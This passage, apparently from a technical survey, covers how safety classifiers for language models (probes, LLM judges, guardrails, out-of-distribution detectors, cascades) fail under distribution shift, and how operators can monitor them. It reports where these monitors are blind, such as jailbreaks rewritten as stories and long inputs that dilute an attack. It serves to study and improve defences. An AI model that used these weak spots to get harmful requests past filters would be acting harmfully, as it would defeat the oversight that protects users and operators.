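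The comparison isn't entirely even. Fomin set the probe's threshold using harmless prompts from the test itself, which an operator facing a new source could do only after collecting some. The guardrails may also have had an advantage if their developers trained them on some of these public datasets, since the probe was not trained on the dataset used to test it.

The rows at a 0.4% false-positive rate matter most for a large service. At that rate, the probe catches about one jailbreak in five, even though its AUC is above 0.9. If 1 input in 10,000 is a jailbreak, the operator gets about 200 false alarms for each one caught.

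Prompted judges have a different weakness, in that their detection rate can depend heavily on the prompt. Fomin gave the same judge four different prompts, and it caught between 11% and 93% of injections. With the prompt that reached 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

### Why a short-context probe fails on a long input

In Google's work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested shifts that a developer can name in advance. They trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and a small number of longer conversations, and used three other kinds of input only for testing: very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The long prompts are mostly code, and the harmless ones average over 900,000 tokens.

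A probe that averages over all tokens fails on such inputs because the attack makes up too little of the text. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens deserve more weight. If token j has an attention score a_j and a harm score v_j, the probe's output is

Σ exp(a_j) v_j / Σ exp(a_j).

Suppose one revealing token has an attention score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. The revealing token then has exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of any other token. It receives 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, because the other tokens together outweigh it. In the Gemini tests, the attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and the simple averaging probe missed 99.1%.

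The MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. It has several heads, each of which gives every token its own harm score. The probe takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

output = Σ over heads h of ( max over tokens j of v_{h,j} ).

Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, so it no longer dilutes the attack. But more text creates more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of pushing the output over the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a flag 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens triggers a flag 59% of the time. In practice, a MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82.1% of them.

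The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This gives a single odd token less influence and prevents the rest of the document from diluting a suspicious passage. Without any long examples in training, the probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the attacks with a similar false positive rate, but cost 22 times as much to train.

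This worked because the developers knew that inputs would get longer and that length affects an average, so they could build a probe whose output depends less on length. Developers cannot make a similar architectural change for an attack style that nobody has described.

### Error rates by type of shift

The table compares three probes with a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge. The first four rows show false positive rates, and the last five show miss rates.

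| Input | In the probes' training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
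| Short attacks | Yes | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attacks | No | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Training on a kind of input didn't guarantee good results on it. The selected probe missed over a quarter of attacks spread over a conversation, although it had trained on some. It had seen only 41 such conversations, compared with 1,928 short attacks.

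A probe that catches known jailbreaks can still miss attacks disguised in other ways. When Kramár and colleagues applied a list of published jailbreak techniques to the short attack prompts, the selected probe missed 2.4% of the disguised prompts, compared with 8.6% of the originals, perhaps because the disguises themselves look suspicious. When a model instead embedded each attack in a natural-sounding story, the probe missed 42.5%. The judge, which assesses the meaning of the text, missed about one in five of these stories.

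The paper gives no error margins for these rates, and some are based on few examples. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a sample of 61, so the selected probe's 11.48% would be 7 false positives, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a sample of 231, although the paper lists 1,718 in the test set. Seven misses out of 231 would give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. With either sample size, the improvement over the attention probe's 87.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

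The paper compares overall test errors, which combine these rates using the same weights that set the threshold. The selected probe beat the averaging and attention probes in at least 99.6% of simulated repetitions of the training. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search program, in only 51%. The simulations vary the random starting points of training but keep the test prompts fixed, so they are evidence of which architecture does better on these prompts but don't provide a margin of error for prompts from another source.

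### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade passes inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and has a language model judge the rest. In the Gemini study, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Flash judged 8% of inputs according to the main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error margins overlap. They also chose the best operating points using the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

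A cascade corrects the probe's errors only where the probe is uncertain. If a new kind of attack scores below the lower threshold, it never reaches the judge. If 30% of harmful inputs in a new product score below that threshold, the cascade misses at least that 30%, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

New traffic can also change the cost of running the judge. If 8% of familiar traffic scores in the uncertain range and goes to the judge, but 40% of a new product's traffic does, the bill rises fivefold. The higher bill is a useful warning because the operator will notice it, but there is no such warning when a new attack gets a low score.

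### Policies the classifier has not read before

A judge that takes its policy from the prompt seems well suited to concept shift, since the operator only has to rewrite the policy text. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They paired each of 265 images with several policies, so the same image might be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. For example, a medical education site might allow nudity that a family platform blocks. They trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on some policies and tested them on 16 policies from familiar families and 12 held-out ones.

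| Tested on | 3B model | 7B model | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar policies | 86.6% | 86.3% | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| Held-out policies | 61.1% | 69.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |

The two trained models were almost as accurate as people on familiar policies, but their accuracy fell by 25.5 and 16.4 points on new ones, where guessing would be right about half the time. People did slightly better on the new policies, so these weren't harder to apply. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that Song and colleagues had not trained on either set, also did better on the new policies and outperformed both trained models there.

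Song and colleagues had tried to prevent this loss. Some of their training data pairs the same image with two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it. Training rewards the model for scoring the forbidden case higher than the allowed one. Without that reward, the 7B model's average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) The pairs helped, but some of what the models learned still applied only to the policies they were trained on.

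These are 12 image policies written in structured English, too few to estimate how often a new policy will cause problems. When an operator edits a judge's policy, the classifier changes and needs a new test with labels that follow the new text.

### The same harm in an agent's log

Moving from chats to agents can lower a classifier's scores even more. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guardrail with F1 scores of 66 to 86 on standard prompt and response benchmarks. It scored 9.8 on ATBench, a collection of AI agent logs. On PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which supply their own policies, it scored 4.3 and 56.7. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 8.3, 8.0 and 70.4 on the same three benchmarks, so the larger size helped much only on DynaBench.

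Pham and colleagues then took 1,000 safety cases and had a language model rewrite each one in several forms, including a conversation, a log from a single agent and a log from several agents working together. They trained the small guardrail on all of these. The training brings the guardrail's internal representations of the same case in different forms closer, and also penalises confidence that the different forms don't support.

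| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guardrail | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| New data only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| New data and both added methods | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The average gain was 45 points, of which 32 came from ordinary training on the new data. The special methods added the other 13. Scores on the original prompt and response benchmarks barely changed.

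The benchmarks were partly new to the model. Its training data included agent logs, so ATBench tested it only on new cases and a new log format. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the model is robust to new tools or new kinds of harm. An F1 score in the mid-60s is about what a classifier would get by flagging everything on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful (66.7).

Even so, the result fits with Fomin's. Reweighting or cleaning existing data helped little, while adding 1,000 synthetic cases in the missing formats turned an almost useless classifier into a mediocre one. Using synthetic cases also makes this remedy cheap, but someone has to know which formats are missing.

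### Why the threshold may not carry over

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the AUC, but it can sharply change both error rates. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 3 for harmful ones. The AUC is then 0.983, and a threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 46% of harmful inputs.

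| Change in all scores on the new source | AUC | False positive rate | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 1 higher | 0.983 | 1.8% | 82% |
| 1 lower | 0.983 | 0.002% | 14% |

With 10 million harmless inputs a day, the upward shift increases false alarms from 10,000 to about 183,000. The downward shift would look like an improvement to anyone judging by the number of complaints, even though the classifier would miss most attacks.

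Such shifts are common in Fomin's results. The threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on two of the mixed datasets to 0.73 on another. Across all the data, 0.01 worked better than the standard 0.5, which means many attacks from unseen sources scored low but still higher than most harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Enron emails made up only a quarter of the harmless prompts but nearly two thirds of these false positives.

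Choosing a model by AUC can also lead a developer to pick the one that is less accurate on unseen prompts. Gemma-3-27B had a slightly higher LODO AUC than Llama-3.1-8B (0.920 against 0.912), but the more accurate of two Gemma probes labelled only 76.2% of unseen prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the Llama probe.

Moving a threshold can also affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs very differently. Kramár and colleagues repeated their selection of probes and thresholds with less weight on misses. For the probe design they had selected, this cut false positives on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but roughly doubled the miss rate on short attacks, from 8.6% to 16.7%. The miss rate more than tripled on long attacks, from 3.0% to 10.0%, and rose from 42.5% to 69.6% on attacks rewritten as stories. These larger losses did not show up in validation because the validation data contained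 only short prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues set their classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but it could flag a much higher share of traffic on a product full of chemistry homework. An operator can restore the intended false positive rate by resetting the threshold using the new product's harmless traffic, which is plentiful. However, the miss rate at the new threshold remains unknown until someone finds and labels attacks from the same product.

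### What a held-out dataset can show about deployment

LODO is good at exposing inflated scores. If accuracy on a dataset falls by 20 points when that dataset is left out of training, the original score depended on having it there, whatever the reason. LODO is much worse at predicting accuracy on new data. The losses in Fomin's study range from 1 to 25 points, so a developer can't reliably predict accuracy on the next product by subtracting 8 points from an ordinary test score.

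It is also hard to tell why a classifier does worse on a new dataset. The topics, style and attacks are new, and the annotators often define "malicious" differently. One of Fomin's datasets, for instance, includes attempts to provoke political bias, while others concentrate on role-play or stolen passwords. A probe trained on the other datasets may misclassify such a prompt because it failed to recognise an attack, or because the annotators of its training data would have labelled the prompt harmless. More varied training data can fix the first problem, but the second requires an agreed policy on what counts as malicious.

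Fomin notes that LODO can overestimate or underestimate the loss on new data. If several datasets were built the same way, leaving one out is too easy a test. If they don't resemble real traffic, the test may be too hard or too easy. A company with years of logs from its own chatbot can train on harmless messages from that product, so it may avoid most of the false positives that LODO predicts, but it has no comparable supply of future attacks. LODO also uses attacks that people wrote before the probe existed, and users who adapt to a filter can reduce its performance more than a change of dataset does.

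Leaving datasets out is still useful for choosing between classifiers and finding gaps in the training data, and each round takes only minutes with linear probes. But even with all 17 results for a probe, a developer can't tell whether its performance on the next product will be closer to that on InjecAgent, where it caught nearly everything, or HarmBench, where it missed more than half.

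## Can a system tell when its classifier has stopped working?

Monitoring software can detect many changes in a classifier's inputs, but it can't reliably determine whether the classifications are still correct unless someone labels some of the new inputs. The problem is worst for missed harmful inputs, because harmful inputs are so rare that even a complete change in them barely alters overall traffic.

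Monitoring can mean three different tasks:

- Out-of-distribution detection flags a single input that looks unlike the training data.
- Shift detection compares a batch of recent inputs with an older batch and tests whether the distribution has changed.
- Accuracy estimation predicts, without labels, what share of the verdicts on a new batch are correct.

### Flagging a single unusual input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags those beyond a cutoff. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label. If a filter gives a message a 55% probability of being harmful, its confidence is 55%. If it gives 2%, its confidence is 98%, the probability it gives to "harmless". An operator might set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

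A distance score uses the classifier's features, the numbers in the last layer before its output. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

1. Run the training inputs through the classifier and record their features.
2. Compute the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for each class and keep the smallest value.
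4. Flag the input if that value exceeds the cutoff.

The matrix scales departures from the average by how much the features usually vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a departure of 5 adds 25 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

Neither the filter's confidence nor the input's distance from the training data measures whether the verdict is right. A death threat in Portuguese can look very unlike an English filter's training data and still get the correct label. An attack rewritten as an everyday story can look ordinary, and the filter can wrongly pass it with high confidence.

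Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to these scores can remove the problem. A classifier trained to tell trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck. In one test, they trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

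Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Confidence scores separated these images from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. In moderation, a detector may likewise flag a borderline insult that annotators disagree about as unusual, even though the training data contains many similar ones.

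The same weakness appeared in a test with a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At a cutoff that passed 95% of familiar examples, over 95% of examples from SNLI, a new dataset, and over 92% from another new dataset also passed. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would have done about as well. However, SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so passing its examples does no harm when the model answers them correctly.

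### Attempts to improve the detectors

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies, including training the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose images had changed in appearance. A moderation filter trained this way might flag more strange inputs but classify ordinary requests in a new style less accurately.

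Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar. It failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

Modelling how likely each input is under the training distribution isn't enough either. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the inputs least likely under the correct model of the familiar data gives an AUC of 0.86. Flagging the highest values gives 0.92, but an operator would need to know which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on to choose that rule.

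Larger models with more training data were better at separating familiar examples from unfamiliar ones. But on a hard benchmark, even a classifier trained on both kinds of example with features from the largest model tested could not fully separate them, and no detector that uses only those features can.

When attacks are rare, even a moderately good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Across 14 image models, detectors based on confidence scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar inputs on average when the cutoff was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Suppose a detector flags 40% of a new kind of attack and 5% of ordinary inputs. On a day with 10 million inputs, including 1,000 such attacks, it would flag 400 attacks and about 500,000 ordinary inputs, so a reviewer would find about one attack in every 1,250 flags.

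### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector trained only on familiar inputs can succeed. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Detection is learnable if some training method's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in its class of detectors as the sample grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

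If every pair of training and out-of-distribution distributions is allowed, no method succeeds for any non-trivial class of detectors. Overlap between the two distributions is enough to cause the failure. For example, hospital staff may have sent a malware question that criminals now send in the same words. The better decision then depends on what share of the senders are criminals, which the hospital training data can't show.

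Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets this condition in principle, but without further assumptions, a detector's training data would have to include nearly all possible familiar messages before it could safely label the rest unfamiliar.

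A more useful result applies when the developer's familiar inputs can come from only a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. This condition is plausible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ clearly in meaning and style, as when a filter for customer-service chats starts to receive program code. Attackers try to violate it by disguising their requests as ordinary ones.

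Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of success. The weaker definition allows the required sample size to vary from case to case, instead of requiring one size that is large enough for every case. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but an operator who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the sample is large enough.

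### Testing whether the traffic has changed

A batch of inputs contains more information than a single one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shift with a two-sample test, which asks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. Their best method reuses the classifier's own outputs:

1. Take a sample of held-out inputs from the original source and a sample of recent inputs.
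2. Run the classifier on both and record the probability it gives to each label.
3. For each label, find the value at which the shares of inputs scoring below it differ most between the two samples. This largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Convert each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
5. With K labels, raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

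A filter with one harm score needs only one comparison. The alarm triggers at a gap of about 1.9 percentage points with 10,000 inputs in each sample, or about 6.1 points with 1,000.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on sets of small images that they had altered in several ways, including rotating the images, adding noise and removing some examples of one class. The table shows how often the method detected the change.

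| Share of inputs altered | 100 new inputs | 1,000 new inputs | 10,000 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The test works best when a change, such as a launch in a new country, affects most of the traffic. It can fail completely if the inputs change but the distribution of the classifier's scores doesn't, as happens when people rewrite harmful requests until they score like harmless ones. According to the paper, the test is no defence against worst-case attacks.

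An alarm doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise objects from photographs taken at angles between 0° and 175° and was then given photographs taken from the other side. The shift test clearly detected the change, but accuracy didn't suffer. The test also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This shift made no practical difference to accuracy. A large service collects enough traffic to detect many such differences.

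### Changes confined to rare harm

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and that attackers replace all their old methods with new ones while harmless traffic stays the same. The old and new input distributions share 99.99% of their probability, so their total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of inputs) is at most 0.0001. No choice of features or test can increase this distance.

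If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that n random inputs include at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This chance is 26% for 3,000 inputs and reaches 95% only at about 30,000. A test with a 5% false alarm rate that uses 3,000 new inputs can therefore detect the change with a probability of at most 31%, whatever its design. In practice the probability would be far lower, because a single harmful input among 3,000 rarely stands out.

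Large services can collect enough inputs, but doing so can take weeks. A gap of 0.0001 is significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only if each sample has about 370 million inputs, which would take 37 days to collect at 10 million inputs a day.

Counting flags is a more sensitive test. Suppose a filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful inputs a day and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, 10,949 flags in total. If a new attack style raises the miss rate from 5% to 90%, the total falls to 10,099. Chance alone would move it by only about 105 on a typical day, so the fall of 850 should be visible at once. However, an 8.5% rise in false alarms would hide it. And as with any review of flagged inputs, the operator can't tell whether the filter is missing more attacks or fewer attacks have arrived.

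### Alarms that respond only to rising risk

Labels allow a more useful test. Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then asking someone to label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required far fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. But the selected inputs are the most unusual, so an attack that looks ordinary is unlikely to be among them.

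Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test in 2022 that is designed to raise an alarm only when the risk itself has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The test also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. By contrast, an ordinary test run once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days if the results are independent.

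Betting against the classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose the operator tolerates a miss rate of 5% and wants to notice if it rises to 20%. The bet starts with one unit of money, and reviewers label a random sample of traffic. Whenever they find a harmful input, the stake changes:

- If the classifier missed the input, multiply the money by 0.20/0.05, or 4.
- If the classifier caught it, multiply the money by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

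At a miss rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, which is 1 before rounding, so the bet is fair. At any lower miss rate, it loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of such a bet ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, so an operator who raises the alarm at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The inputs don't have to be independent, as long as each harmful input has at most a 5% chance of being missed given everything that came before.

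If the miss rate is 20% from the start, the bet reaches 20 units after about 25 harmful inputs on average. It reacts more slowly to a later change, because a long run of catches uses up most of the money. If the miss rate rises to 20% after 100 catches in a row, the bet takes about 145 more harmful inputs to reach 20 units. Starting new bets at intervals shortens the delay, but the operator must divide the 5% among them.

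If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 250,000 random inputs to find 25 harmful ones. Labelling only flagged inputs would not work, because the classifier has already caught every harmful input among them. The test's betting money would only shrink, and the alarm would not go off even if the classifier missed almost all other harmful inputs.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

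Because labels cost so much, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled data from the original source.
2. Find the confidence level below which the same share of those examples falls.
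3. Predict that the error rate on new data equals the share of new inputs below that level.

If a filter gets 4% of 10,000 validation examples wrong, the method finds the confidence level that exactly 400 of them fall below, say 0.71. If 9% of the inputs to a new product fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate there is 9%. The estimate is accurate if the number of low-confidence inputs matches the number of misclassified ones, even if they aren't the same inputs.

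There is no guarantee that a system can tell when its classifier has stopped working. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out only if assumptions about the shift determine the correct labels for that data. They also show that no method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift without information about which has occurred.

Suppose half the inputs in a test set are harmful, and a filter misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 46% of inputs in the test but only 10.8% in a new product. If the false positive rate hasn't changed, the drop could mean that only 10% of inputs are now harmful and the filter still misses 10% of them, or that half are still harmful and it now misses about 80%. The operator can observe only the filter's verdicts, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

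| If the change is | Harmful share in the new product | Overall error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 10.0% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 18.8% | 8.5% | 44% |

The unlabelled data fits both label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the two error rates stay the same and fewer inputs are harmful. Under covariate shift, each verdict is as reliable as before, so 9.3% of unflagged inputs are still harmful, and many more inputs are now unflagged.

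ATC was still more accurate than earlier methods in most tests. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| New data | ATC | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new users | 1.6 | 2.3 to 17.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 7.1 | 10.8 to 16.7 |
| Entity-13 images, familiar subtypes | 4.2 | 10.5 to 11.1 |
| Entity-13 images, new subtypes | 6.6 | 20.6 to 22.0 |
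| Non-living-26 images, familiar subtypes | 10.3 | 15.6 to 17.2 |
| Non-living-26 images, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.3 to 31.5 |

The estimates were worst for new subtypes within familiar classes, and a new style of attack is this kind of change. An estimate that is off by 7 points is of little use for a filter with an error rate of a few per cent. Unlike the disagreement-discrepancy bound, ATC is also not designed to give cautious estimates.

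ATC also wrongly counts a well-disguised attack as correctly classified, because the filter is highly confident that the attack is harmless. Such attacks would barely affect even a perfect estimate of overall error, because harmful inputs are so rare.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach compares many models. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested a large collection of models on an old dataset and a new one, and described a pattern called accuracy on the line. After rescaling, the models' accuracies on the two datasets often lay close to a straight line, so the models that did best on the old data also did best on the new. Exceptions included Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and some artificially corrupted photographs.

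Finding the line requires labels from the new dataset. A later method avoids this by measuring how often pairs of models agree, which often follows a similar line. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with nine other ways of predicting accuracy, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, it measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

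| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement between models | Difference in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CivilComments | Demographic groups mentioned | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.10 |
| Amazon | Reviewers | 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| CheXpert | Ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.75 |

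Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, the most common test in earlier papers, but did much worse on many natural changes. On Camelyon17, the agreement method tended to rank worse models higher, which is consistent with the exception found in 2021.

The toxic-comment result is encouraging for ATC and agreement, but another method had a correlation of −0.85 on the same data, so an operator who picked it would have favoured the worst models. An operator with only one classifier also can't tell from a good ranking whether the classifier's accuracy is 90% or 60%.

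The failures on small groups seem to come from shortcuts. Most training photographs of blond people in CelebA show women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues tested single categories of a dataset without a strong shortcut, average correlations for five methods ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. This pattern is a bad sign for safety classifiers trained on single-class datasets, which can contain strong shortcuts.

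### A second model that looks for the first one's errors

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested error prediction directly on safety classifiers. Their work at Microsoft is meant for services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read customers' inputs. A separate evaluator receives an input and the guardrail's verdict, then predicts whether the verdict is correct. They trained or prompted evaluators with labelled examples and tested them under LODO on 13 public datasets.

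The simplest evaluator marks every verdict as correct, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. The table shows how many percentage points the best evaluator of each type gained over that baseline. GPT-5.4 received instructions and ten labelled examples, the fine-tuned models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the small networks took numerical summaries of the text as input.

| Guardrail | Guardrail accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Small network |
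|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | +25.8 | +14.8 | +14.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | +11.2 | +8.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | +13.6 | +6.8 | +3.1 |

Granite Guardian, the weakest guardrail, gained most, partly because it had more errors to find. The GPT-5.4 evaluator removed about 62% of its errors, compared with 35% of Qwen3Guard's and 44% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. With only three guardrails, two of them almost equally accurate, this is at best weak evidence that evaluators remove a smaller share of errors from more accurate guardrails. Results also varied by dataset. The evaluator with the best average for Qwen3Guard outperformed it on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

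Calling a yes-or-no verdict wrong means giving the opposite label, so the evaluator is in effect another safety classifier. Its best accuracy on unseen datasets ranged from 79% to 84% across the guardrails, and, like the guardrail it checks, it may not generalise to new settings. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model than the guardrails.

The evaluators were better at ranking verdicts than at estimating accuracy. Among those that gave probabilities, even the best was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the scores to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. They suggest accepting the highest-scoring verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger model. With errors among accepted verdicts limited to 10%, the best evaluators accepted between 24% and 36% of all verdicts. When stricter privacy rules limited the evaluator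 to a scrambled numerical representation of the text, it accepted 14% for one guardrail and under 2% for the other two.

These public datasets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than live traffic does. Suppose an evaluator flags 60% of a guardrail's misses and 1% of its correct verdicts. On a day with 10 million inputs and 50 misses, it would flag 30 of the misses and about 100,000 correct verdicts. A stronger model could review all the flagged verdicts, but, as in any cascade, it would never receive an attack that both the guardrail and the evaluator had missed.

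## Which guarantees can an operator give after deployment, and what do they cost?

An operator with labelled examples that resemble current traffic can set a threshold that keeps the miss rate or the false positive rate below a chosen limit on average. Several methods extend that limit to changing traffic, but each needs a further assumption about the change, or labels that are expensive because harmful inputs are rare.

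### Setting a threshold by ranks

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a list of scores to set a threshold with a guarantee. The operator collects 999 harmful examples that were not used in training, runs the finished classifier on them and sorts the scores. The system then flags every input that scores at or above the tenth-lowest score. The expected miss rate is at most 1% for any classifier.

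The proof depends only on ranks. Adding the next harmful input to the 999 gives 1,000 scores, which the proof assumes are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The classifier misses the new input only if its score is below the tenth smallest of the other 999. In that case at most nine of them score lower, so the new input is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. The chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only reduce this chance, because the system flags an input that scores exactly at the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version.

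The 1% is an average over calibration sets. Each set of 999 examples gives a threshold with its own true miss rate, which is above 1% for about 46% of sets and above 1.6% for about 5%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that their own threshold misses at most 1% can use the fifth smallest score as the threshold instead, which leaves a 2.9% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%. But this lower threshold flags more harmless inputs.

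It is an average over types of harm too. If 1% of harmful requests use a cipher and the classifier misses every one of them, the overall miss rate can still be 1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this problem for the tool calls of AI agents. It gives each kind of field in a call its own threshold and its own risk budget, chosen so that

(violations let through in calibration + 1) / (number of calibration fields + 1) ≤ budget.

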